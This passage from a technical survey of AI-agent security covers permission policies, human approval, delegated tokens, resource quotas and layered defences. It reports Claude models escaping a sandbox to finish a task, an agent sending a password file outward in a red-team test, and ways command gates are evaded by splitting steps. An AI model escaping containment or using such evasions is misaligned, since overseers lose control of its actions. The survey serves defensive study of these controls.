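| AGENTCAP, by Suresh and Gao (GPT-5.4) | 33.2% → 0% | Seven fewer of 97 |

The attack figures for Progent differ partly because Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that Suresh and Gao included. Both attacks steer an agent to a particular hotel, as the swindler does in the booking example, and Progent can't stop attacks of that kind.

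Suresh and Gao attribute Progent's lost tasks to policies that allowed only the values the model had predicted. But they wrote AGENTCAP's policies from the benchmark's task descriptions and left them unchanged during the tests, while Progent had to generate a policy from each request. The comparison therefore reflects both any difference between the systems and the advantage of policies written by people who knew the tasks in advance. Suresh and Gao also ran each test only once.

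Most of Progent's effect came from the first policy, written before the agent had read any outside text. That policy alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. Only 6% of the later policy changes widened the agent's rights. In the main test, Progent approved all of these wider rights automatically, to imitate a careless user. With human review no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who rejected malicious recipients and never gave unrestricted access to sensitive tools.

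On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections to Progent: it controls tool calls but not misleading text in the agent's answer, its guarantees depend on correct policies, and injected text may cause an update that loosens those policies. Shi and colleagues accept the first two. Progent's approval step addresses the third only if the approver refuses harmful changes. Even with automatic approval, attacks aimed at the update process raised the attack success rate only slightly.

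Tests with planted instructions measure the model's resistance and the policy together. Tiffany and colleagues tested the policy alone by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely, then checking whether the policy leaves any way to carry out the attack. Their system, Sapien, writes policies that depend on what the agent has already done. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy lets the agent make a payment only after reading the list of invoices, only to Acme, and only for an amount on that list.

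On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies blocked 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools. Agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. The researchers also tested Sapien on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, with attacks they wrote to misuse the tools each task required. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 65% of these attacks and the simple list blocked 32%. One attack changed a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. Such attacks are hard to block because the agent needs permission to write the report, and the harm comes from the report's content.

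### Human approval

A permission can require a person's approval before the agent acts, but that approval can be too broad. If someone approves "use the bank", the agent can make any payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that limits each approval to a single use and to the exact command that will run, so an agent can't get one command approved and then run another. In tests of the whole system, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

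Approval also works only if people pay attention. Anthropic links the 93% approval rate among Claude Code's users to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with too many requests. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because users who judged every request correctly would also approve 93% if that share of requests were harmless. To measure how well users supervise their agents, Anthropic would need to know what share of the harmful requests users approved.

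Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of permission requests by 84%. This gives users more time to review each remaining request, but they may not use it. The reduction in requests also doesn't measure the reduction in harm, since most of the requests that disappeared may have been for harmless actions.

Anthropic's usage data also shows that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may be supervising the whole task instead of each step. This works only if they notice a problem before the agent does something an interruption can't undo, such as making a payment.

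Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a model decides which actions to approve. The model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

More detailed approval requests may also help human reviewers. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Pay €2,400 to an account that isn't on the supplier list" gives a person more to judge than "Allow access to the bank?"

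### How policies go wrong

A policy is often too broad because the request behind it was vague. Sapien is designed to take the owner's request as given, so if the owner tells an agent to "sort out the accounts", it may write a policy that allows harmful payments.

Policies written in advance can also be too narrow, because their author has not seen the data. One of Sapien's policies required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Others left out a lookup tool that the agent needed. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates an agent's applications from one another, completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. OpenAI warns that such friction can push people towards tools with less oversight.

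Some rules contradict each other. Suresh and Gao's checking program found that no agent could ever use the right to delete a customer in their own example policy, because one rule required the agent to hold another right first and a different rule prohibited holding both. Software can find such contradictions, but it can't detect whether a policy's writer trusted the wrong source. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AGENTCAP used a field that the policy's writers had forgotten to mark as untrusted.

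A refusal can also have lasting effects. AGENTCAP lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each refused request. Under the default settings, a new agent starts at 0.80, the minimum score for sending money in the sample policy. One mistaken refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and each normal action then recovers 1% of the remaining distance to 1. The agent would need 79 normal actions before it could send money again.

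Policies become harder to check as exceptions accumulate. At Tymshare, Hardy found that each new rule allowing programs to open files created security problems in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. When he last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

### Passing rights to another agent

An agent may give part of its work to another agent, which then needs some of its rights. If it shares its owner's password, the helper gets everything the owner can do. AGENTCAP instead lets the first agent issue a more limited token, under these rules:

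- The action and the object stay the same.
- The number of uses can't increase.
- The expiry time can't be later.
- The number of times agents can pass the right on must decrease at each step.

If the invoice agent may make three payments in the next minute, it could let a helper make one in the next 30 seconds, but it couldn't let the helper make four or read the firm's mail. Before the helper pays, AGENTCAP checks every signature back to the original token and confirms that nobody has revoked a token along the way. In its designers' tests, it rejected all nine attempts to expand a delegated right or use it in an unrelated session. These rules limit each helper separately, so the platform must also count the helpers' payments against one total. Otherwise, the invoice agent could let two helpers make three payments each.

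An agent can also misuse another agent's rights without receiving them. A research agent with no access to the bank might read a planted instruction and ask the invoice agent to make a payment. The invoice agent would then make the payment using its own valid right, becoming a "confused deputy". *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates such attacks and proposes mandatory rules outside the agents' control. The proposed system completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

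The invoice agent's platform should therefore treat a message from another agent as untrusted text, even if both agents have the same owner. Anthropic warns against trusting a subordinate agent's report more than the web page it is based on, because the report may contain an instruction planted in the page.

Delegated rights are also harder to withdraw. According to OpenAI, stopping a task may leave its tokens valid at other services, and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already under way. An operator who suspects the invoice agent has to both stop it and its helpers and cancel all their tokens. If the operator misses a token, having it expire after 30 seconds limits the harm.

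## How much may one agent consume?

The invoice agent's permissions determine which suppliers it may pay, but they don't stop it from checking the same invoice ten thousand times. Each check uses the platform's machines and costs the firm money for model calls. A quota limits how much one agent or owner may consume. It protects the other agents on a machine and protects owners from their own agents' mistakes.

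### What can run out

| Resource | What the platform counts | Usual response at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Seconds of use | Make the agent wait |
| Memory | Bytes in use | Slow the agent or end a program |
| Storage | Bytes on disk | Refuse to write more |
| Processes | Programs running at once | Refuse to start another |
| Network | Bytes or connections | Delay or refuse traffic |
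| Model tokens | Tokens read and written | Refuse the next model call |
| Paid services | Money spent | Refuse the purchase |
| Human attention | Requests awaiting approval | Hold back further requests |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and model providers charge for each one a model reads or writes.

Some of these resources are easier to take back than others. A kernel can give the processor to another agent within a fraction of a second, so a shortage of processor time only slows the agents down. The kernel can't give one agent's memory to another without moving the data in it to disk or ending the program. Money can't be taken back once an agent has spent it.

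### Measuring use and charging for it

To enforce a quota, a platform needs to identify which agent made each request and who owns that agent. It measures what the request uses, adds this to the agent's and owner's totals, and compares each total with its limit. As with access rules, this has to happen outside the agent.

A kernel can check a memory request against a limit before granting it, because the program specifies the amount. The length of a model's reply, and therefore its cost, isn't known until the model has finished. Suppose an agent has $1 left and sends ten requests at once, each costing $0.50. If the platform checks only the spending recorded so far, all ten pass and the agent spends $5. The platform can prevent this by reserving the highest possible cost of each request in advance and returning what the request doesn't use. It then refuses some requests that the agent could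 have afforded, because most replies are shorter than the maximum.

### Permits in Telescript

Quotas for agents are about as old as commercial mobile agents. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes General Magic's Telescript system, in which every agent could carry a permit that could limit its lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computation it used, called its allowance. According to *More crypto in real life…* (1994), Telescript measured the allowance in "teleclicks", and the permits were partly meant to protect users from paying for a badly programmed agent that ran out of control.

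If an agent's permit let it create other agents, it had to share its allowance with them, so it couldn't get more computation by copying itself. The agent's owner, the place it visited and the operator of the surrounding network could each set a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed.

Telescript destroyed any agent that exceeded one of these numerical limits, which could leave the owner with no result. White's sample shopping agent therefore gave itself a stricter permit that allowed it only 90% of its time and computation, and kept the rest for the trip home. When an agent exceeded a limit it had set for itself, Telescript notified it instead of destroying it. An agent with an allowance of 1,000 units would stop shopping at 900 and could still return to report what had gone wrong.

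### Java and AgentScape

Many later mobile-agent systems used Java, and several agents could run inside one Java program as separate threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. The operating system could measure only the whole program's resource use, and Java measured individual threads poorly, so it was hard to tell how much each agent used.

Researchers at Cornell University added the missing measurements with JRes, a resource-control library. It used code outside Java to control processor time and rewrote Java programs to control their memory use. In *Resource Control for Java Database Extensions*, Czajkowski, Mayr and colleagues applied JRes to functions that users add to a database server. Java could stop these functions from reading one another's data, but one user's function could still slow down everyone else's by using too many resources. With JRes, the server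 could monitor and limit each function's consumption.

In AgentScape, agents could negotiate with a host over the type, amount and price of resources. AgentScape's hostile-world policy then enforced the agreed amounts as limits. Oey and colleagues point out that owners also need protection, since they may have paid for resources that the host doesn't deliver. They suggest that a trusted third party could monitor both sides. AgentScape also checked the owner's signature on an agent's code before starting it, so the host knew whom to charge.

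### Linux control groups

On Linux, platforms usually limit machine resources with control groups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes them as a tree in which every process belongs to exactly one group. A new process starts in the same group as the process that created it, so an agent can't avoid its limit by starting other programs. Limits on a group also apply to all the groups below it, so an operator can let an owner divide a quota among several agents without their total exceeding it.

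The operator can give each group a weight, and the kernel divides processor time among the active groups in proportion to their weights. Suppose one owner has one agent and another has nine, all constantly busy. If each agent has its own group and the weights are equal, the second owner gets 90% of the processor time. If the operator instead creates one group per owner, with equal weights, and puts each owner's agents inside it, each owner gets half.

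*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds for a group's memory use. Above the lower one, the kernel slows the group down and tries to recover memory from it. If the group reaches the upper one and the kernel can't recover enough memory, the kernel ends a program in the group. The kernel can also freeze a group, which pauses all its programs until someone resumes them.

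### What coding agents use

Zheng and colleagues measured 144 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks, without resource limits. They used two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average duration of a task | 5.8 minutes (Haiku), 10.8 minutes (GLM) |
| Average processor use | 13% of one core (Haiku), 8% (GLM) |
| Memory for the agent software alone | About 185 MB |
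| Peak memory, depending on the task | 197 MB to 4 GB |
| Usual length of a burst | 1–2 seconds |
| Fastest change in memory use | About 3 GB in one second |

Most of the large bursts occurred while the agent was running a tool, such as a program that tests code. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Other tasks were much steadier. The study covers one agent program and one collection of coding tasks, so an agent that answers email may behave quite differently.

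These bursts make it hard to choose a fixed limit. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a sample sandbox configuration for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The configuration allows one processor core, 1 GB of memory and 0.5 GB of temporary storage. That is more than five times the memory Claude Code needs between bursts, but the most demanding task would have hit the memory limit and failed.

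Past runs are only a rough guide, because an agent may solve the same problem differently each time. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Agents also repeated failed commands, and memory sometimes accumulated from one attempt to the next, by up to 502 MB. A memory limit that is high enough for the first attempt may therefore be too low for later ones.

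### Forty agents on one machine

Suppose a host has 64 GB of memory and forty agents, each with a limit of 4 GB. Together they can request 160 GB. The operator could reserve the full 4 GB for each agent, but then only 16 agents would fit. If they behaved like the coding agents above, those 16 would use about 3 GB in total between bursts, leaving 95% of the memory idle.

The alternative is overcommitting, which means promising more memory than the machine has and relying on agents not to need it all at once. Between bursts, forty agents would use about 7.4 GB. If fourteen reached 4 GB at the same time while the others stayed between bursts, the total would be 60.8 GB. A fifteenth would bring it to 64.6 GB, and the machine would run out of memory. If each agent spent 2% of its time at its peak, on average fewer than one would be at its peak at any moment, and fifteen would almost never peak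 together by chance.

But peaks may not be independent. Owners often schedule jobs on the hour, and a malicious owner with fifteen agents could make them all fill their memory at once. The operator can guard against this by putting each owner's agents in a group with a memory limit of, say, 12 GB, which is enough for only three agents at their peak. Several owners could still overload the machine together, so the operator also needs a plan for a memory shortage.

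When memory runs short, slowing some agents down can be enough to avoid ending any of them. Zheng and colleagues replayed three recorded memory patterns at 50 times their original speed. Their combined demand was about 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without the researchers' control system, the kernel ended one of the three programs. With it, the two low-priority programs waited at times and all three finished, with the high-priority one taking 2.8% longer. The test was small and used recordings instead of live agents, and the system needs a modified Linux kernel. Waiting helps only if another agent soon releases memory. If every agent needs to keep what it has, the operator still has to end one.

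### Rate limits and divided identities

A rate limit controls how often an agent may make requests. In a common design, each agent has a store of credits that starts at *b*, refills at *r* credits per second and never exceeds *b*. Each request uses one credit, so the most an agent can send in *T* seconds is:

maximum requests = *b* + *rT*

With a burst size of *b* = 100 and a refill rate of *r* = 10 per second, an agent can send 100 requests at once and up to 700 in a minute. The burst size lets an agent that has been idle send many requests together, while the refill rate limits its long-term load.

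If each agent has its own limit of 700 requests a minute, an owner with twenty agents can send 14,000. If all twenty draw on the owner's single pool of credits, their combined maximum is 700. This works only if the platform knows that the agents have the same owner, which a Sybil attack conceals.

A platform that charges for each request doesn't need to know whether several identities belong to one owner, because the same number of requests costs the same whether they come from one identity or twenty. A platform could reserve free use for verified owners and charge everyone else. It could also set one shared limit for all new accounts. That would protect the service from overload, but an attacker with many new accounts could use up the whole allowance and keep honest newcomers out.

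### A $50,000 loop

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. A financial-services company used an agent to correct anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across an empty value in a damaged record, and its tool for formatting such records failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions, though no attacker was involved.

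A rate limit meant to protect the machines might not have helped. Spread over a full hour, 15,000 calls come to about four per second, well below the ten in the example above. But each call cost about $3.33, so a $500 budget would have stopped the agent after 150 calls, or about 36 seconds at that rate. This would have limited the bill but not necessarily the disruption, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases.

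A budget must block further spending when the money runs out. According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), OpenAI's spending alerts only notify customers, who must turn on a separate hard limit if they want requests to fail. Anthropic lets an organisation set an overall monthly limit and lower limits for individual workspaces. Once spending reaches a limit, Anthropic refuses requests and states when access will resume.

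Lichtenberg (2026) reports a smaller loss in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*. Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, found that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. He called the loss "pretty annoying" but not a large sum. Churchill (2026) explains in *The token wallet that refilled itself* that the agent's prepaid account charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Because of these automatic refills, the prepaid balance did not limit spending, although it appeared to.

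### How large should a token budget be?

Agents use many tokens because a language model doesn't remember earlier steps by itself. The harness usually sends it the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds *s* tokens, the input over *n* steps adds up to:

total input = *s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

With 2,000 new tokens per step, 50 steps require 2.55 million input tokens and 100 steps require 10.1 million, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the input. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that input still accounted for most of the cost of coding tasks.

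In one study, eight models each attempted 500 programming problems four times. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller spread, a factor of 1.34, across repeated runs with identical task descriptions. Replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%.

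Agents are poor at forecasting their own resource use. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict it, the predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. A trial run gives a better estimate. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, one run costing eleven cents reduced the typical error in predicting later costs from 161% to 36%. If a trial suggests that a task will cost $2, a budget of $6 leaves room for ordinary variation and stops a run that would otherwise cost $60.

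A larger budget improves an agent's results only a little. Bai and colleagues compared the four runs of each problem and found that success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. But some of those runs succeeded, so a budget that stopped them early would have prevented wasted effort but also lost some correct solutions.

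Operators can also limit the number of steps an agent takes. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied stop after a maximum number of steps and report to the user. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, recommends combining such a cap with a token limit at the gateway through which the agent reaches its model. Bertram also puts each tool behind a circuit breaker, which blocks calls to the tool after repeated failures. In the accounting case, a circuit breaker might have ended the loop after the formatting tool failed a few times.

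### Limits that stop honest work

A limit can stop an agent partway through a job. If the invoice agent runs out of money for model calls after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. The platform can reduce this risk by checking before each payment that enough of the budget remains to finish the job. It can also keep a small reserve for closing down, as White's shopping agent did.

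Ending an agent's program also destroys work in progress. Zheng and colleagues note that a restarted coding agent loses the context it has built up and may take a completely different route. In their tests, starting the container and the agent software took 31–48% of the total task time. They therefore recommend slowing or freezing an agent before ending it. Freezing preserves the agent's work but doesn't free its memory for others.

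The system also puts each command in its own control group inside the agent's. If a test program uses too much memory, the kernel can end that program and leave the agent running. The agent then receives a message saying how much memory the command used and suggesting a smaller job. Agents can also declare in advance that a command will need a lot of memory. A malicious agent could exaggerate, so a declaration should affect only how the platform divides that agent's quota, not its size.

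### Shared services that nobody pays for

Some resource use is hard to attribute. Heo notes that the top group in Linux includes resource use that the kernel can't associate with any other group. Memory also still counts toward the group in which a program first used it, even after the operator moves the program to another group.

One agent's request may create work for other agents or shared services on the platform. Jansen and Karygiannis observe that an agent flooded with messages has to use some processing just to reject them. A platform could count that processing against the sender's quota instead of the recipient's. The same rule can apply to databases, directories and other shared services, if each service can identify the caller. In OpenAI's test environment, where agents' traffic brought down the package service, every run used the same login, so a quota on that login would have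 restricted all the runs, including those that had caused no trouble.

Human reviewers are a shared resource too. A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. If forty agents each submit ten requests that day, 160 will go unanswered unless the reviewer spends less time on each. A daily quota of six requests per agent would cap the total at 240. An agent that reaches its quota should still have to wait for approval, because letting it proceed without approval would reward agents for asking too often.

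### Harm that needs few resources

Quotas give little protection against harmful actions that use few resources. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that manages services on Kubernetes and shuts one down with a single command, by setting its number of running copies to zero. Sending a stolen password to an outsider uses just as few resources.

A platform can count such actions directly, as the hotel platform does with bookings, but a limit of one shutdown a day still allows that one shutdown. Podala Narasimha instead proposes a permission rule under which agents may change the number of copies but never set it to zero. Kubernetes itself would enforce this, so the rule would apply even if an agent used a stolen token to get around the usual gateway. Podala Narasimha hasn't yet measured how well the proposed controls work.

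## Do several imperfect controls add up?

Quotas don't stop a single harmful command, scanners miss some malicious skills, and sandboxes have flaws, so platforms use several controls together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares layered controls to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice does no harm if the next slice covers it. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the consensus is that no single control is enough for agents that use tools, and that operators should combine several independent ones. Independence matters because a second control that misses the same attacks as the first adds no protection.

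### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose vetting misses 10% of attacks and the sandbox fails on 5%. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both. If the failures are independent, an attack that passes vetting is no more likely than any other to defeat the sandbox, and the share that gets past both is:

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this multiplication as the claim behind layering, and warns that it needs correcting where independence fails. In the worst case, every attack that defeats the sandbox also passes vetting. Both controls then fail on 5% of attacks, and vetting adds no protection. *SAGE* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between:

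share that defeats both = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two miss rates, and *r* is the correlation between the failures, which is zero if they are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% of attacks get past both controls, five times as many as if the failures were independent.

Adding controls can't reduce the risk from a failure that disables all of them. Suppose something disables every control at once in 1% of cases, and the rest of the time two controls fail independently and both miss 0.5% of attacks. Up to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1.5%, of attacks then succeed. A third control that misses 10% lowers this only to about 1.05%, and adding more controls can't guarantee a rate below 1%.

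These figures are averages over a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who knows both controls will look for attacks that defeat both, and will succeed at a higher rate.

### Do checkers miss the same attacks?

Similar safeguards failed together long before AI agents existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. It also cites a test of twelve language models on 224 problems, where a majority vote among five of their programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

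*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the assumption on 560 agent actions that a checker should block. One checker was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched an action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict.

| Pair of checkers | Missed by each alone | Expected to get past both, if independent | Got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
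| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models from one company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Pairing models from different companies brought no clear improvement. A checker's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added when combined with other checkers. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed.

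The results also depend on what happens to doubtful cases. One model referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. If the reviewer stops all 47, the model misses 1.4% of the actions, but if nobody reviews them, it misses 9.8%.

The match between 1.3% and 1.4% rests on only seven actions that got past both checkers. Yang concludes that the test detected no link between the checkers' failures, which doesn't show that they are independent. Yang also developed the rule set, most of the test actions came from the same project, and the test included no attacker who adapted to the checkers. On 87 actions in cloud and infrastructure systems, which the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 53%, so a control can fail independently of the others and still miss many actions.

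### One failure that defeats several controls

Different kinds of control can still depend on the same person or password. An administrator who can approve skills, edit the sandbox's list of addresses and raise quotas can undo all three controls through carelessness or malice, and so can anyone who steals that administrator's credentials. In Maiti's healthcare company, an AI agent that audits the other agents' security had access to all nine of their machines, which made it the most valuable target. Maiti keeps the log of its actions where the agent can't change it, and suggests dividing scanning and repair between two separately authorised systems.

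One wrong verdict can also disable the steps after it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, that asks a language model whether an action complies with a policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check returns "allow". Two later guards would block the action if a checker reported an error, but the safety check has already turned the error into an ordinary approval.

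Agents and checkers that use the same model tend to share its blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They recommend mixing models but give an example where this didn't prevent a shared error. In a public experiment in 2025, four agents running models from different companies spent four days searching for a contact list that one of them had made up. Another agent had created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed.

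### Which control addresses which threat

In this table, "main" means a control can often stop the threat by itself, and "partial" means it catches some cases or limits the loss.

| Threat | Admission | Vetting | Sandbox | Permissions | Quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious author | Partial | Main | Main | Main | Partial |
| An honest agent misled by prompt injection | Little | Little | Main | Main | Partial |
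| An agent that oversteps | Partial | Little | Main | Main | Partial |
| A crowd of false identities | Main | Partial | Little | Little | Partial |
| Runaway consumption | Little | Little | Partial | Little | Main |

Admitting authors based on their record gives only partial protection against a malicious author, who can return under a new name. Quotas limit how often a harmful act can happen but don't prevent the first one. All five controls can miss a skill that does harm while doing its stated job, as money-radar did by recommending products that paid its publisher.

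When prompt injection misleads an honest agent, admission and vetting do little because they take place before the agent reads the harmful text. The sandbox and permissions block whatever the task doesn't need, but the agent can misuse the access it does need. Podala Narasimha notes that a hijacked agent can still write a misleading summary. The agent must also be able to contact its model, so private data it reads goes to the model's provider even under the strictest network rules.

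When an agent oversteps, its past record with the same model and task may have given some warning, but vetting finds nothing wrong with the code. The sandbox and permissions are the main defence, although the agent may look for a way around them. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and says more capable models are better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

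**False identities.** Admission checks stop one owner from registering many false identities only if the operator verifies who owns each agent. Vetting can detect the same code submitted under many names. Sandboxes and permissions apply to each agent separately, so a thousand false identities get a thousand sets of rights. Quotas help if all of an owner's agents share one, but the operator must again know who the owner is.

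**Runaway consumption.** A loop often starts with unexpected data, and each step may be permitted. The sandbox can cap memory and processor time on its own machine, but not the bill from an outside model provider. A quota can cap that bill if the operator has set it on the right resource.

False identities and runaway consumption each have only one main control. If the operator verifies owners badly or sets the wrong quota, no other layer makes up for it.

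### When the user and the model both miss the attack

In Anthropic's February 2026 test, Claude Code sent a file of passwords to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. The employee who pasted in the request and the model were both safeguards that could have caught the problem, but they read the same text and treated it as routine work. Anthropic believes a human contractor would have done the same.

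Anthropic inferred from how the attack worked that only limits on the environment would have stopped it, but the company doesn't report repeating the exercise with those limits in place. The 25 tries all used the same request, so they measure only how reliably that request worked.

The exercise illustrates how poorly a miss rate measured on one kind of attack predicts the miss rate on another. On a Gray Swan benchmark of planted instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 failed on about 0.1% of single attempts, and on 5–6% after attackers had adapted over 100 attempts. Using 0.1% in the multiplication for this exercise would have been wrong by a factor of almost a thousand.

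### A clean scan and a permitted action

Taneja and Weber (2026) argue in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that a scanner judges whether a skill is malicious, but an operator must separately decide whether an agent may perform a particular action on a particular machine. They compare this to a bank, which checks a customer's identity when opening an account but still screens every later transfer.

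Three scanners and ClawScan had all rated 29,257 of 66,192 ClawHub skills clean. A search of all 66,192 found that 705 of the skills rated clean contained an instruction that many operators forbid agents to follow unattended. Of these, 658 told the agent to download code from the internet and run it. Others told it to read credentials (23 skills) or use a destructive command (20).

A single company published 506 of the 705 skills, all with the same installation command. The other 199 came from 134 publishers. One person checked a random sample of 100 and found that the detector had been right about 92. Most of those 92 were ordinary installers, and none showed signs of malice. A two-person start-up might accept them while a bank prohibited them, so a scanner without information about the operator can't determine whether to allow them. But the reviewer read only the documented commands and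 could have missed a skilled attacker, so some of the 705 may still be attacks that the scanners didn't detect.

Taneja and Weber then had an agent install skills that had been rated clean but documented a forbidden action. In 23 of 53 cases the agent tried to perform one, and their own product, a gate that checks each command before it runs, stopped it every time. These agents were not trying to evade the gate. When Taneja and Weber rewrote forbidden commands in eight different ways, the gate recognised an average of 52%. It recognised none of the commands rewritten in the three ways that split one forbidden step into several harmless-looking ones. The gate also runs on the same machine as the agent, which could switch it off.

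The gate and the registry's scanners flagged 680 skills in common, compared with about 754 if their flags were unrelated. Taneja and Weber don't claim that this proves independence. The figures count flagged skills, whereas the multiplication depends on which attacks both controls miss. Their stronger argument is that the two controls examine different things. A scanner can detect that a skill demands far more access than its purpose requires, while a gate can stop an action that no scanner would have flagged.

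They suggest that a bad scan result should tighten the gate's rules for a skill. Operators should be wary of also giving a skill a looser sandbox and wider permissions after a clean result, because one mistake by the scanner would then weaken all three controls.

### Two layered designs

Two designs from 2026 show how much of the case for layers still rests on reasoning.

| | Healthcare (Maiti) | Kubernetes (Podala Narasimha) |
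|---|---|---|
| Layers | Four: gVisor, access keys kept outside the agent, approved addresses, and rules for handling untrusted text | Seven: identity, access rules, sandbox, network, tool gateway, data and secrets, and monitoring |
| Tested | An audit of the settings on nine agents' machines | Nothing measured; four attacks traced on paper |
| Only proposed | Most of the full design, which later sections call a "migration target" | The combined design |

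The abstract of Maiti's paper describes the four layers as deployed, but the paper's comparison of successive versions lists gVisor, the outside keys and the per-agent address limits only under the target version. The results from 90 days of operation therefore seem to reflect simpler protections, such as firewalls, network logs and written rules for the agents. The audit found four serious problems with exposed keys and settings files, which the company fixed the same day. The audit shows that such reviews can find configuration mistakes, but it didn't test whether the layers stop an attack.

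Maiti also matched the design against eleven cases from an earlier study of OpenClaw agents and claims in the abstract that it covers all eleven. According to the paper's table, the design directly addresses eight and partly addresses one. Another is outside its scope, and the last was useful cooperation that needed no defence. Although the design has four layers in total, it has two layers against only three of the eight cases it directly addresses, and one layer against the other five. Two of those five depend entirely on the rules for handling untrusted text, which Maiti calls the most brittle layer because the model has to follow them.

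Podala Narasimha assigns at least two layers to each of ten threats. For example, both the gateway and Kubernetes refuse an agent's command to shut down a service. These are separate programs, but both enforce the same written ban, so an operator who forgets an exception in one may forget it in the other. Podala Narasimha proposes a direct test, switching off the upper layers and checking that each lower one stops the attack alone, but nobody has yet reported running it on this design.

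### What the layers cost

Automatic checks need not cause much delay. Taneja and Weber's gate took about 68 milliseconds per action. Human approval takes far longer, and the gate interrupted the agent for approval 170 times during 53 installations, an average of 3.2 times per installation. Letting ordinary commands run without approval would have reduced the average to 0.5.

Adding layers also takes money and labour. In Podala Narasimha's comparison of cloud services, Microsoft charges extra for filtering connections by site name, and Amazon's Kubernetes service has no ready-made sandbox, so customers must install and patch their own.

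Wrongful refusals accumulate because any one layer can block an action. Suppose five controls each independently refuse 2% of legitimate actions. Together they refuse 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and a task with ten actions has a 64% chance of at least one refusal. Strictness can also make a control useless. *The Same Zero* (2026) cites a defence that used a model to judge where remembered text came from. Its strict setting blocked every legitimate action, and its permissive setting let 98.4% of attacks through.

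False confidence is harder to measure. Suppose an agent controls an account with €10,000 and 5% of attacks succeed, so the expected loss is €500 per attack. The operator adds vetting, calculates a new success rate of 0.5% by assuming the two controls fail independently, and gives the agent an account with €200,000. The expected loss per attack is now €1,000, twice what it was with one control. If the controls' failures have a correlation of 0.3, the expected loss is about €5,000.

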